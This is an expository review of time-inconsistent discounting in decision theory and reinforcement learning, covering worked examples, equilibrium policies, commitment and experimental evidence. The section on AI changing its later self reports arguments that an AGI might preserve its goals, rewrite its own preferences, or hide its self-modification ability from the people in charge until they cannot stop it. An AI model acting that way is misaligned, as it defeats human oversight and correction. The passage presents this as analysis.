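Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse. Consider three questions about the same two amounts:

- Today, would you rather have 100 today or 110 tomorrow?
- Today, would you rather have 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31?
- On day 30, would you rather have 100 at once or 110 on day 31?

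Stationarity requires the agent to give the same answer to both questions asked today. Time-invariance requires the same answer to both questions about an immediate 100, one asked today and the other on day 30. Time consistency requires the same answer to both questions about days 30 and 31. Each property must hold for every pair of amounts and dates, but one pair is enough to show how four agents differ.

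| Agent | Today: 100 today or 110 tomorrow? | Today: 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31? | On day 30: 100 at once or 110 on day 31? | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 110 | 110 | 110 | All three |
| Hyperbolic in the delay, k = 0.2 | 100 | 110 | 100 | Time-invariance only |
| Hyperbolic in the date, k = 0.2 | 100 | 110 | 110 | Time consistency only |
| Exponential, but γ falls from 0.95 today to 0.85 on day 30 | 110 | 110 | 100 | Stationarity only |

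Halevy proves that any two of the properties imply the third, and the three questions show why. If the two answers given today agree, and the two answers about an immediate 100 agree, then all three answers are the same.

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents like the one in the last row. At each date the agent applies a single discount factor to its whole future, but that factor, and so the agent's objective, changes from date to date. The agent would be consistent if it applied each day's factor only to that day's step and knew all the factors in advance. Suppose it uses 0.95 for every step up to day 30 and 0.85 for the step from day 30 to day 31. Today, the 100 on day 30 is worth 21.5 and the 110 on day 31 is worth 20.1. On day 30, they are worth 100 and 93.5, so the agent prefers the 100 both times.

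Halevy notes that most researchers implicitly assume time-invariance, which makes stationarity and time consistency equivalent. Under that assumption, someone who gives different answers to the two questions asked today must later abandon a plan. Without it, this does not follow, and some students in Halevy's classroom experiments gave non-stationary but time-consistent answers. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, extend the three definitions from single payments to whole streams of consumption. They also quote a 1964 paper by Koopmans and co-authors, who warned that stationarity of the ranking that guides present decisions implies nothing about the ranking a period later.

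The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* objects that time-invariance is a stronger assumption than it seems. Suppose you like an occasional glass of wine, but not every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but you will have a glass in nine days. You may want wine today but not in ten days. When the tenth day comes, you still want none, so your preferences are consistent. They are not stationary, and they are not time-invariant in Halevy's sense, because today you want wine that same day and ten days later you don't.

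The objection does not invalidate Halevy's proof, but it shows that time-invariance can fail without a change in a person's tastes. The wine drinker has the same tastes throughout but is in a different situation on day 10. If the state records the last drink, as it recorded the last meal in the earlier example, these preferences can be represented with a single discount factor.

The three properties also show that exponential discounting is not the only time-consistent way to value the future. Strotz's theorem covers agents that add up weighted rewards. Epstein and Hynes's recursive function is not such a sum, but it is stationary. A person who uses it at every date is also time-invariant, and therefore time-consistent.

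### When does the Bellman equation still work?

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, classify discount functions by two conditions. Let D(s,t) be the weight that an agent uses at date s for a reward at date t. One condition is multiplicativity:

D(s,t) = D(s,u) D(u,t) for any date u between s and t.

The other, which they call time homogeneity, is that D(s,t) depends only on the delay t−s. This is time-invariance under another name.

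Multiplicativity is essentially Lattimore and Hutter's condition. If every weight is positive and the present always has a weight of 1, the common factor α_j must be 1/d^1_j, and their equation becomes d^1_t = d^1_j d^j_t. The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 violates this equation. Today it gives day 30 a weight of 0.143, and on day 30 it will give day 31 a weight of 0.833. The product is 0.119, but the weight it gives day 31 today is 0.139.

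If both conditions hold, the weights for delays a and b satisfy d(a+b) = d(a)d(b). Under mild technical assumptions, only exponential functions have this property.

The Bellman equation needs multiplicativity because it calculates today's value of future payments by multiplying their value tomorrow by a discount factor. No single factor works for the hyperbolic agent. A payment of 100 due tomorrow is worth 83.3 today and will be worth 100 tomorrow, a ratio of 0.833. A payment of 110 due in 31 days is worth 15.3 today and will be worth 15.7 tomorrow, a ratio of 0.972. An agent that expects both near and distant payments therefore cannot calculate today's value from tomorrow's total alone.

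Ko and Huh distinguish three ways to depart from exponential discounting:

- If the weights are multiplicative but depend on the date, a Bellman equation still holds, with a discount factor that changes from date to date. The agent that is hyperbolic in the date uses 0.833 on day 0 and 0.972 on day 30. Its best action may depend on the date as well as the state, so it can no longer keep one value per state.
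- If the weights depend only on the delay but are not multiplicative, the Bellman equation fails. Hyperbolic discounting in the delay is the usual example.
- If neither condition holds, the agent has both problems. The agent whose γ falls from 0.95 to 0.85 is in this group. It can still use an ordinary Bellman equation to work out each day's plan, but it needs a different equation when γ changes, and the new plan may contradict the old one.

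### What can inconsistency cost?

In the worst case, an inconsistent agent gets no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop once, at any step t, and receives a reward of t/(t+1) when it does. It receives nothing before then. The agent has a fixed look-ahead of two steps, the present one and the next. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. At every step it plans to stop at the next one, so it never stops and never receives a reward.

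At step 1, an exponential agent with γ = 0.9 plans to stop at step 3, because the discounted values of stopping at steps 1 to 4 are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832. At step 3, stopping is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent stops as planned.

A hyperbolic agent can also postpone a task for ever, especially when the effort comes before the benefit. Suppose a chore gives the agent a utility of −10 on the day it does the chore and 18 the day after, and k = 1. Doing the chore today is worth −10 + 18/2 = −1. Doing it tomorrow is worth −5 + 6 = 1, and doing it in two days is worth about 1.2, more than on any other day, so the agent plans to wait. It makes the same calculation every day and never does the chore. Strotz called this the "mañana effect". An exponential agent either wants to do the chore today or does not want to do it at all, because further delay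 multiplies both utilities by the same number.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports this kind of postponement in a simulation. At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or forgo it, and forgoing it for six steps in a row earned a reward of 1,000. One hyperbolic agent planned at every step to take the 4 now and start on the six steps right after. It kept postponing for all 200 steps and collected 792, compared with 33,000 for an agent that always worked towards the large reward. Exponential agents kept to their plans at all ten discount factors tested.

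Only one of the eleven hyperbolic settings produced the postponement. In the others, the agent either always took the small reward or always worked towards the large one, so an inconsistent discount function need not cause inconsistent behaviour in a particular task. The exact setting is not informative, because the reported agents became more patient as the hyperbolic parameter rose, but under the printed formula they should become less patient.

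Lattimore and Hutter make a similar point about game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead. These programs seem to be seriously inconsistent only rarely in practice, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

### Small inconsistencies and small losses

Rounding a discount factor or cutting off very distant rewards can make an agent slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter give an upper limit on the resulting loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The loss is the value of the plan that is best at date 1 minus the value of what the agent actually does, both calculated with the discount weights of date 1. The agent here replans at every step without foreseeing that it will replan again.

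Let D_{i,j} be the total difference between the weights used at dates i and j, added up over all dates from the later of the two onward. Let t be the first date from which the rest of the original plan is worth at most ε, judged by the weights of date 1. Then the loss is at most

ε + D_{1,t} + (D_{1,2} + D_{2,3} + … + D_{t−1,t}).

The sum in brackets adds up the changes from each date to the next. If the agent is consistent, putting the weights on a common scale makes all these changes zero. For exponential discounting, this means using γ^t, where t is the calendar date.

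Suppose an agent uses exponential weights with γ = 0.9 but ignores every reward more than a fixed number of steps away. If it counts 50 steps, the loss is at most about 0.10, while a reward of 1 on every step would be worth almost 10. If it counts only 10 steps, the loss is at most about 4.5, and a reward of 1 on every step would be worth about 6.5. The bound therefore rules out a large loss when the agent looks 50 steps ahead, but not when it looks only 10 steps ahead.

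Small changes in an agent's discount weights from one date to the next can add up to a large loss if there are many of them. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that ignores the present step and gives the same small weight to each later step before a deadline. At any time it can start a stream of rewards close to 1 per step, and the stream is very slightly better the later it starts. Because the agent does not count the immediate reward, it always prefers to start at the next step. With a weight of 0.001 per step and a deadline at step 1,000, the weights used at one date differ from those used at the next by a total of only 0.001. The original plan is worth about 0.999, but the agent waits until the last moment and gets about 0.001.

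## What can an agent do if it knows its preferences will change?

An agent whose ranking of plans will change can keep to its first plan, make a new plan at every step, or choose today with its later choices in mind. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines a policy for each approach and compares the three in an example about a gym.

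The agent can buy a gym membership, which costs 1, or go home, which ends the task. Once it has a membership, it can exercise, which costs 16, or go home. If it exercises, it enjoys a benefit of 30 one step later. The discount function is hyperbolic, d(t) = 1/(1+t), so at the start the full plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Going home at once is worth 0, so the agent would like to buy the membership and exercise. But after the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the agent would rather go home.

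- A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out. It buys the membership and exercises, which is worth 1 at the start.
- A naive agent works out the best plan afresh at every step, as if it would never replan again. It buys the membership and then goes home, which is worth −1 at the start.
- A sophisticated agent takes the best action given what it will actually do later. It knows that it would not exercise, so it goes home without buying the membership, which is worth 0.

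Skalse and Abate prove that the three policies coincide under exponential discounting. An exponential agent never changes its ranking of the remaining plans, so replanning gives the same plan. A sophisticated agent considers changing only one action at a time, but this is enough under exponential discounting. If no single change helps in any state, the policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. In the gym example, all three agents buy the membership and exercise if γ is above about 0.59, and go home at once if it is lower.

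A resolute agent may need to know the date as well as the state. Suppose an agent with the same hyperbolic weights is driving to a shop, and traffic determines whether it arrives after one step or five. At the shop it can take 100 at once or 130 one step later. At the start of the drive, the agent values these options at 50 and 43.3 if the drive takes one step, and at 16.7 and 18.6 if it takes five. The resolute agent takes the 100 after a short drive and waits for the 130 after a long one. Naive and sophisticated agents compare 100 with 65 on arrival, however long the drive took, so they always take the 100.

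### A game between successive selves

Lattimore and Hutter treat sophisticated choice as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses a single action and discounts rewards as the agent does at that step. A policy is an equilibrium if, after every possible history, the player whose turn it is cannot gain by changing its action while all later players follow the policy. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

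If the game has a last step, the agent can find an equilibrium by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and working back to the present. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and stop, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1 the agent gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. At step 2 it gives the remaining two steps weights of 3 and 1.

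The step-2 self values taking the 3 at 9 and the alternative at 6, so it takes the 3. The step-1 self therefore expects continuing to be worth 2 + 3 = 5, and it takes the 4 immediately because it values that at 8. It would value the rewards 1, 1 and 3 at 9, but it can't rely on its step-2 self to collect them. A naive agent would try for those rewards and end up with an outcome that its step-1 self values at only 5.

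If the tempting reward of 3 at step 2 falls to 1, the step-2 self prefers to carry on to step 3, so the step-1 self can continue and get its 9. Making one option worse has changed the first choice and made the first self better off. This could not happen to an agent that maximized a sum with one fixed list of weights, because lowering a reward on one path can never make that path more attractive. Lattimore and Hutter prove that sophisticated choice is not ordinary maximization with some other discount function, using a task that leads to either version by chance.

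Backward induction starts from the last step, so it can't be used on a task that has none. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expected discounted value of all rewards after a given date approaches zero as that date moves further away. Discount weights with a finite sum always meet the last condition, but hyperbolic weights meet it only if the rewards eventually become small enough.

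The proof cuts the task off after some number of steps, finds an equilibrium by backward induction, and repeats this with later and later cut-offs. Only finitely many actions are available after each history, so there is a sequence of these equilibria in which the action chosen after each history eventually stops changing. The resulting policy is an equilibrium of the endless task because events after a very late cut-off hardly affect any player's total.

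There may be more than one equilibrium. In the earlier example, the agent can stop once, at any step t, for a reward of t/(t+1), and counts only the present step and the next. A sophisticated agent waits if it expects to stop at the next step, because the reward will be larger. If it does not expect to stop then, it stops now, because it gives no weight to anything later. Stopping and waiting must therefore alternate, which leaves exactly two equilibria. One is to stop at odd steps, which gives the agent 1/2 at step 1, and the other is to stop at even steps, which gives it 2/3 at step 2.

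Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self, which moves first, should choose the better equilibrium by waiting. But waiting is better only if the step-2 self follows the same equilibrium. If that self expects its successor to stop, it will wait too. A compromise in which every self stops with probability 1/2 also fails, because waiting at step 1 is then worth only 1/3 to an agent that could have 1/2 at once. Lattimore and Hutter are surprised that so few people have studied how the players would settle on one equilibrium, and they see the problem as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

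Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, note that an equilibrium without randomization may not exist, even with finitely many states, when the agent's action can depend only on the current state. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which allows the action to depend on the whole history.

One of Cao and Wang's examples, slightly simplified, can be pictured as a leaking pipe that costs 2 a day until someone repairs it, with an extra cost of 4 on the day of the repair. A cost t days away is weighted by half of 0.99^t plus half of 0.01^t, so the weights begin 1, 0.5, 0.49 and 0.485. Repairing the pipe today costs 6, while leaving it for tomorrow costs 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. A rule of always repairing the pipe therefore fails, because today's self would leave the job to tomorrow's. Never repairing it also fails, because that costs about 101,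 compared with 6 for repairing it today. The agent can instead repair the pipe on every third day of the calendar, if it still leaks. Without a calendar, it must repair the pipe with a probability of about 48 percent each day, which makes today's self indifferent between repairing and waiting.

### Paying for commitment

A sophisticated agent can benefit from restricting its later choices. In the gym example, a guarantee that it will exercise raises the value of the task from 0 to 1, so at the start the agent would give up as much as 1 unit of value for the guarantee. A naive agent would give up nothing, because it already expects to exercise. In Lattimore and Hutter's three-step example, commitment raises the value from 8 to 9. Since a reward at step 1 has a weight of 2, the agent would give up at most half a unit of immediate reward to commit.

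A penalty can work as well as a guarantee. If the agent owes a fine of 2 when it goes home after buying the membership, going home is worth −2 and exercising is worth −1, so it exercises and never pays the fine. Miller and Yampolskiy describe someone who wants to play video games today and clean a room tomorrow, but knows they will make the same excuse tomorrow. This person could promise a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow, or clean half of it today.

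The arrangement works only if the later self cannot cancel it, because after buying the membership, the agent would pay up to 1 to get out of a promise to exercise.

Strict commitment can also be harmful when something unforeseen may happen. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the agent injures itself after buying the membership, which raises the cost of exercising from 16 to 40. If a device forces it to exercise even when injured, the plan is worth −0.2, so the agent would rather stay at home. With the fine of 2, the agent exercises if it is healthy and pays the fine if it is injured, and the plan is worth 0.7.

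Knowing that its preferences will change sometimes doesn't help an agent that can't commit to a plan. In the earlier example of a chore with a utility of −10 on the day and 18 the day after, the hyperbolic agent would rather do the chore on any later day, or never, than today. So a sophisticated agent puts the chore off every day, whatever it expects its later selves to do, and never does it. It would give up about 1.2 units of utility for a device that forced it to do the chore in two days.

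If the same chore comes up every day, the agent may manage without a commitment device. Suppose the chore has a cost of 10 on the day it is done and a benefit of 18 the next day. With quasi-hyperbolic weights of β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, doing it just once, today, is worth −10 + 0.475 × 18 = −1.45, while doing it every day for ever is worth −10 + 9.5 × (18 − 10) = 66. If the agent's rule is to do the chore every day but give it up for good after one missed day, today's self compares 66 with 0 and does the chore, so the rule is an equilibrium. Never doing the chore is also an equilibrium. If there is a known last day, the rule is no longer an equilibrium. The last self skips the chore whatever happened before, so the self before it gains no future chores by doing its own and skips it too, and so on back to the present.

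### Computing resolute and equilibrium policies

A resolute agent keeps its first weights, so the Bellman equation still works for it, with a discount factor that changes from date to date. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, write it as

Q_t(s,a) = r + [d(t+1)/d(t)] E[max Q_{t+1}(s′,a′)].

Here Q_t(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s at date t and following the best plan afterwards, and the maximum is over the next action a′. In the gym example, the hyperbolic weights give a factor of 1/2 for the first step and 2/3 for the second. Exercising is worth −16 + (2/3) × 30 = 4, so buying the membership is worth −1 + (1/2) × 4 = 1, as before. A naive agent starts again with a factor of 1/2 after the purchase, so it goes home.

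Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl developed this approach for continuous time in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*. In their main case, which Ko and Huh later used as a benchmark, the agent is unsure how likely the task is to end. The longer the task has lasted, the lower that risk probably is, so the agent discounts less as the task goes on but remains time-consistent.

In an endless task, the hyperbolic factor approaches 1, and repeated use of the Bellman equation may no longer converge, so Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping the factor. With k = 1 and a cap of 0.99, the agent discounts hyperbolically for about the first hundred steps and exponentially after that.

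They also compared resolute and naive agents with the same hyperbolic discount function on 50 Atari video games. They trained each agent on 40 million frames and repeated the training three times per game. The resolute agent did better in 39 games, with a mean improvement of about 40 percent and a median of 18 percent. It still did considerably better than a replanning agent that was also given the current time.

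This is good evidence that the choice between the two agents matters in practice, but not that keeping to a plan itself helped. The resolute agent's discount factor rises towards 1 as a game goes on, while the naive agent stays as impatient as it was at the first step. Atari scores count late points as much as early ones, so the resolute agent may have done better partly because it was more patient for most of the game.

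Moghimi and colleagues call their agent time-consistent, but it is resolute in the sense used here, because its later selves would prefer a different plan if they discounted afresh. Computing an equilibrium policy takes more work. Each self applies its own weights to the same future rewards, so backward induction has to store the expected rewards at every later step, whereas for an exponential agent it only has to store their total value.

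Ko and Huh use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition from control theory for choosing the best action at each moment, instead of value functions. This requires an estimate of how much a small change in the state would change the total value of future rewards. The program first learns a rough policy by simulation. For a given state and date, it then simulates many futures under that policy, applies that date's discount weights, and calculates how the total responds to a small change in the starting state. It then chooses the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state.

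Ko and Huh tested the method on an investor who discounts hyperbolically and must decide how much to consume and how much to put into risky assets. The average error in consumption, measured against the known equilibrium, was 0.0035, compared with 0.064 for the best competing method and 0.47 for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. When the investor's impatience also varied over time, the new method's errors were about 0.007, compared with about 0.12 for the rough policy alone. The comparison with PPO is uneven because PPO learns by trial and error without a model, while Ko and Huh's method needs a simulator through which it can calculate derivatives.

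Cao and Wang add a small bonus for randomness, called entropy regularization, to each self's reward. Each self then has a single best response to its successors, which gives every action a positive probability and better actions higher ones. They prove that an equilibrium exists with this bonus, even with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, if the rewards and transitions satisfy certain growth limits. As the bonus shrinks to zero, these equilibria lead to an equilibrium of the original problem, which may be randomized.

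One way to find such an equilibrium is to guess the value of the future, calculate each self's best response, work out what the future would be worth if every self behaved that way, and repeat. If discounting is strong enough, the error shrinks by at least a constant proportion each time. With weak discounting, the calculation may never settle. In the pipe example, if the discounted cost of still having a leak tomorrow is about 51, nearly every self repairs the pipe. That behaviour lowers the cost to about 3, which is less than the extra 4 for a repair today, so almost no self repairs it in the next round. The cost then returns to about 51, and the calculation alternates forever. With the bonus, there is exactly one equilibrium, at a cost of almost 4, but this procedure does not find it.

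### Does inconsistency make an agent irrational?

Some argue that inconsistent preferences are irrational because other people can exploit them. In an example from Miller and Yampolskiy, an agent with hyperbolic weights and k = 1 per day can choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it prefers the 30, but on Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it switches to the 16.

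Suppose the agent starts with a claim to the 16. On Monday a trader offers to swap it for a claim to the 30 and charges a fee of 1, and the agent accepts. On Tuesday the trader offers to swap the claims back for a fee of 0.5, and the agent accepts. It now has the 16 it started with but has paid 1.5 in fees, and the trader can repeat both swaps next week.

This works only on a naive agent. A sophisticated agent foresees on Monday that it will swap back on Tuesday, so it values Monday's offer at −1 + 15.5/2 = 6.75. It refuses, because keeping the original claim is worth 8. The trader could still charge it almost 2 for an irreversible swap, but Monday's self would then get the claim it paid for.

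A different argument is that an inconsistent agent defeats its own plans, even if nobody exploits it. The sophisticated agent in the gym example never gets the outcome it likes best at the start. One reply is that this is a loss only by the first self's standards. Exercising is worth 1 at the start and −1 after the purchase, and the discount function gives neither self authority over the other. One might side with the first self because it is further from the temptation, or with the later self because it has to do the exercising, but either choice needs a reason from outside the agent's preferences.

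Miller and Yampolskiy use the usual economic definition of rationality to defend inconsistent preferences. An agent is rational if it can compare all its options, its preferences are not circular, and it chooses what it most prefers. This definition does not require preferences at different dates to agree. Miller and Yampolskiy quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described a person's life as a succession of selves whose preferences may conflict. They argue that a person can disagree with their past self without either being irrational, just as two people can disagree with each other.

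The definition won't persuade someone who thinks rationality includes agreement over time. The point about authority doesn't cover losses that are worse for every self. For example, all the selves would prefer 16 on Tuesday without fees to 16 with fees. In the example of the daily chore, every self gets 66, counting from that day on, if the agent always does the chore, and 0 if it never does. A sophisticated agent may still end up in the worse equilibrium. But two rational people can also fail to cooperate when both would gain from it, so this outcome does not show that any one self has chosen irrationally. The case for calling naive agents irrational is much stronger, because they keep making wrong predictions about their own behaviour.

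### An AI that can change its later self

People can rarely rewrite their own preferences, but an AI system might be able to. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. They argue that if its preferences emerge unpredictably from its code, they will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This inference is weak, because even if most discount functions are inconsistent, a given way of building an AGI may be unlikely to produce one. They also suggest that an AGI could inherit inconsistent preferences from people, or that its programmers could choose them.

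The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro has argued that an advanced AI would usually try to preserve its goals, since an AI with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. He allows exceptions, such as changing one's preferences to influence how other agents behave. Miller and Yampolskiy apply the exception to an AGI's later selves, which are in effect other agents with different preferences. An AGI that discounts by 1/(1+t) could rewrite its discount function as

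1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of steps since the change. At the moment of the change m is 0, so the AGI's current ranking of plans stays the same. From then on, the discount weights keep their original proportions, which is the condition for time consistency. If the agent in the gym example did this at the start, exercising would be worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 after the purchase, and it would exercise.

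Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the AGI could instead constrain its later self by reducing that self's intelligence or resources, or by corrupting its information. The later self would know that its predecessor had been better able to make decisions, and might follow the old plan because a new one could be worse. This would fail if the later self could face more situations than the earlier one could plan for. A less intelligent self might also make serious mistakes.

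Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AGI might not change its preferences. Its creators may have made such changes impossible, perhaps to protect goals they consider safe. It may dislike changing its preferences, or have other ways to control its later choices. If it plans to turn against the people in charge of it, it may hide its ability to change itself until they can no longer stop it. It may also be in a hurry, because the universe is expanding and any delay puts some distant resources permanently out of reach.

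The last complication comes from relativity. The new discount function depends on m, so the AGI needs a clock, and clocks run at different rates depending on speed and gravity. If an AGI sent a copy of itself to another star at high speed, the copy would return with a smaller m and might prefer different trade-offs. A later self could even travel fast, or stay near a black hole, to change how much time had passed for it. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose an AGI's preferences to make them time-consistent, which would make its behaviour somewhat easier to predict.

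## How do people, animals and language models discount?

Much of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from experiments on pigeons and rats. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes the usual method. An animal learns that one lever gives a small reward soon (for example, one food pellet at once) and another gives a larger reward later (two pellets after three seconds). On many trials the experimenter offers only one of the levers, so that the animal experiences both outcomes. On the remaining trials it can press either.

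### Mazur's adjusting delay

James Mazur (1987) looked for the delay at which an animal is indifferent between two rewards. A few pigeons chose between 2 seconds of access to grain after a fixed delay and 6 seconds of access after an adjustable delay. Mazur lengthened the adjustable delay by one second if a pigeon chose the larger reward on both free choices in a block of trials, and shortened it by one second if the pigeon chose the smaller reward both times. Once the adjustable delay settled, he changed the fixed delay and repeated the procedure.

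Let S be the delay of the smaller reward, L the delay of the larger one at indifference, and m the number of times more the larger reward is worth when both are immediate. An exponential discounter is indifferent when γ^S = mγ^L, which gives

L = S + ln m / (−ln γ).

A hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when 1/(1+kS) = m/(1+kL), which gives

L = mS + (m − 1)/k.

Both equations are straight lines, with a slope of 1 for exponential discounting and m for hyperbolic discounting. Suppose m is 3 and a pigeon will wait up to 2 seconds for the larger reward when the smaller one is immediate. If the smaller reward is instead delayed by 10 seconds, the pigeon will wait up to 12 seconds for the larger one if it discounts exponentially and up to 32 seconds if it discounts hyperbolically.

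Mazur's pigeons produced lines with slopes above 1. Exponential discounting cannot produce such slopes for any value of m, because m only moves its line up or down. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* applies the same test to a simulated agent and adds the prediction for a third curve, 1/t, whose line also has a slope of m but passes through zero. Mazur's lines started above zero, as 1/(1+kt) predicts.

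Rats have similar discount curves. In *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails to Encode Deliberative Strategies*, rats chose between an immediate reward and one delayed by 0 to 16 seconds. Fitting Mazur's curve to their indifference points gives a k of about 0.08 per second, so a reward loses half its value in about 12 seconds.

Animals also postpone work. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes a later experiment in which Mazur let pigeons choose between pecking a key 5 times after 6 seconds and pecking it more often after 20 seconds. They accepted up to 30 pecks to delay the work by 14 seconds. If each peck is equally unpleasant, the simple hyperbola 1/(1+kt) can explain at most about 17 pecks (5 × 20/6), however large k is. Either the extra pecks bother a pigeon less than the first few, or the discount curve for effort has a different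 shape.

None of these experiments shows an animal going against its own earlier choice. An experiment by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green (1972) came closer to showing this. Their pigeons always chose 2 seconds of grain immediately over 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second delay. Some time before this choice, the pigeons could peck one of two keys. One key led to the choice, and the other led only to the larger, later reward. When the choice was only moments away, the pigeons pecked the key that led to it. When it was further off, they increasingly pecked the key that led only to the larger reward.

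### Asking people about money

Richard Thaler (1981) asked students to imagine that they had won money in a lottery and to name the later amount that would be as good as the prize now. Only about 20 people answered each version of the questionnaire, and nobody received any money. The median answers for a prize of $15 were:

| Delay | Amount as good as $15 now | Annual discount rate | k per year |
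|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | 345% | 4.0 |
| 1 year | $50 | 120% | 2.3 |
| 10 years | $100 | 19% | 0.6 |

The rates are continuously compounded. An exponential discounter with utility proportional to money would give the same rate in each row, and a hyperbolic one would give the same k. The students' rate fell even faster than it would under hyperbolic discounting.

Frederick and colleagues compared several decades of such measurements in their 2002 review. The estimated annual rates ranged from below zero to many thousands of percent. Studies with longer delays tended to find lower rates, but this relationship disappeared among studies with delays longer than a year. This pattern is closer to quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate drops once early on, than to a curve whose rate keeps falling for decades.

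Another weakness of Thaler's questions is that every interval began immediately, so the short intervals were also the near ones. Daniel Read (2001) separated length from nearness by dividing two years into three eight-month periods. People discounted more over the three periods combined than over the undivided two years, but at about the same rate in each period. Their discount rate seemed to depend on the length of an interval and not on how soon it began.

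Leonard Green, Nathanael Fristoe and Joel Myerson (1994) avoided this problem by keeping the interval between two hypothetical payments fixed and adding the same delay to both. People tended to choose the smaller, earlier payment when it was close, and the larger, later one when both were far enough away. Exponential discounting cannot produce this change, whatever the utility of money.

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) asked 13,629 people in 61 countries about delayed money, using local currencies. They looked for present bias and four other departures from exponential discounting, including steeper discounting of small sums than of large ones, and found them consistently across the sample. People with low incomes did not differ significantly from others in these patterns, but a country's inequality and wider financial situation did correlate with its people's choices. High inflation, for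 instance, is a good reason for even a perfectly patient person to take money early.

People answer all the questions in these surveys on one date, so their answers test stationarity. As Halevy's result implies, the answers show time inconsistency only if people's preferences are also time-invariant. Someone with rent due today may choose 100 today over 110 tomorrow, but 110 on day 31 over 100 on day 30. If no rent is due on day 30, they may still prefer to wait for the 110 when that day comes.

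### Following people over time

James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger (2012) used real money and took more care over its delivery. Ninety-seven students divided tokens between an earlier and a later payment, with a higher return on tokens saved for later. The earlier date was the same day, a week away or five weeks away. Each student also received $5 on both dates, so they had to collect two payments however they divided the tokens. Andreoni and Sprenger estimated annual discount rates of roughly 25 to 35 percent and found almost no present bias, with β close to 1.

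One interpretation is that earlier experiments measured distrust and inconvenience. Another is that money is the wrong thing to study, because people do not have to spend a payment on the day they receive it. Someone with savings can choose the later payment and still buy lunch today.

Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) compared how people discount money and work. About 80 participants completed the study, in which they transcribed blurred Greek letters and played a simplified version of Tetris. They first divided the tasks between two future dates, then divided them again when the first date arrived. A random draw decided which division counted. The second time, they assigned about 9 percent fewer tasks to the first date than they had planned. The estimated present-bias parameter β was about 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money.

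This design records people's revisions to a plan, so it does not require the assumption of time-invariance. Participants might still have learned something in the meantime, such as how tedious the letters were. But many seemed to expect that they would want to revise their plan. More than half chose to make their first division binding when this was free, although few would pay even a small sum for it.

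Halevy also offered the same students choices between dated payments again weeks later. Some students kept to their non-stationary answers, while others gave stationary answers at first and then changed their minds. A single session would have misclassified the first group as time-inconsistent and the second as time-consistent.

Meta-analyses find that people are present-biased on average, but their estimates of how much differ. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles that used Andreoni and Sprenger's method and put the average β between 0.95 and 0.97. Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang (2021) included other methods and found averages of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. Both teams found signs that researchers are more likely to report strong present bias than weak. After correcting for this, the second team put the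 overall average at 0.87. An agent that does not otherwise discount would give up 100 today for anything above about 104 later if its β were 0.96, but would require more than 151 if its β were 0.66.

### Several discount rates in one brain

Dopamine neurons respond to cues that predict a reward, and in standard models the response reflects the reward's discounted value. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.5 per second would respond 12.5 percent as strongly to a cue for a reward three seconds away as to a cue for the same reward delivered immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would respond 73 percent as strongly.

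Paul Masset and colleagues (2025), in "Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain", measured these responses in mice. The response fell steeply with delay in some neurons and gradually in others. They also estimated each neuron's discount factor in a second task, from slower changes in its activity as the mouse approached a reward. The two estimates were correlated, which suggests that the discount rate is a property of the neuron rather than the task. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* cites two other studies that found several timescales in dopamine neurons and in the striatum, a region that receives their signals.

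A single discount factor therefore describes these neurons poorly. But the recordings cover delays of seconds in trained animals, and do not establish how the brain combines the signals to make a choice, let alone how a person decides about a pension.

### How patient are language models?

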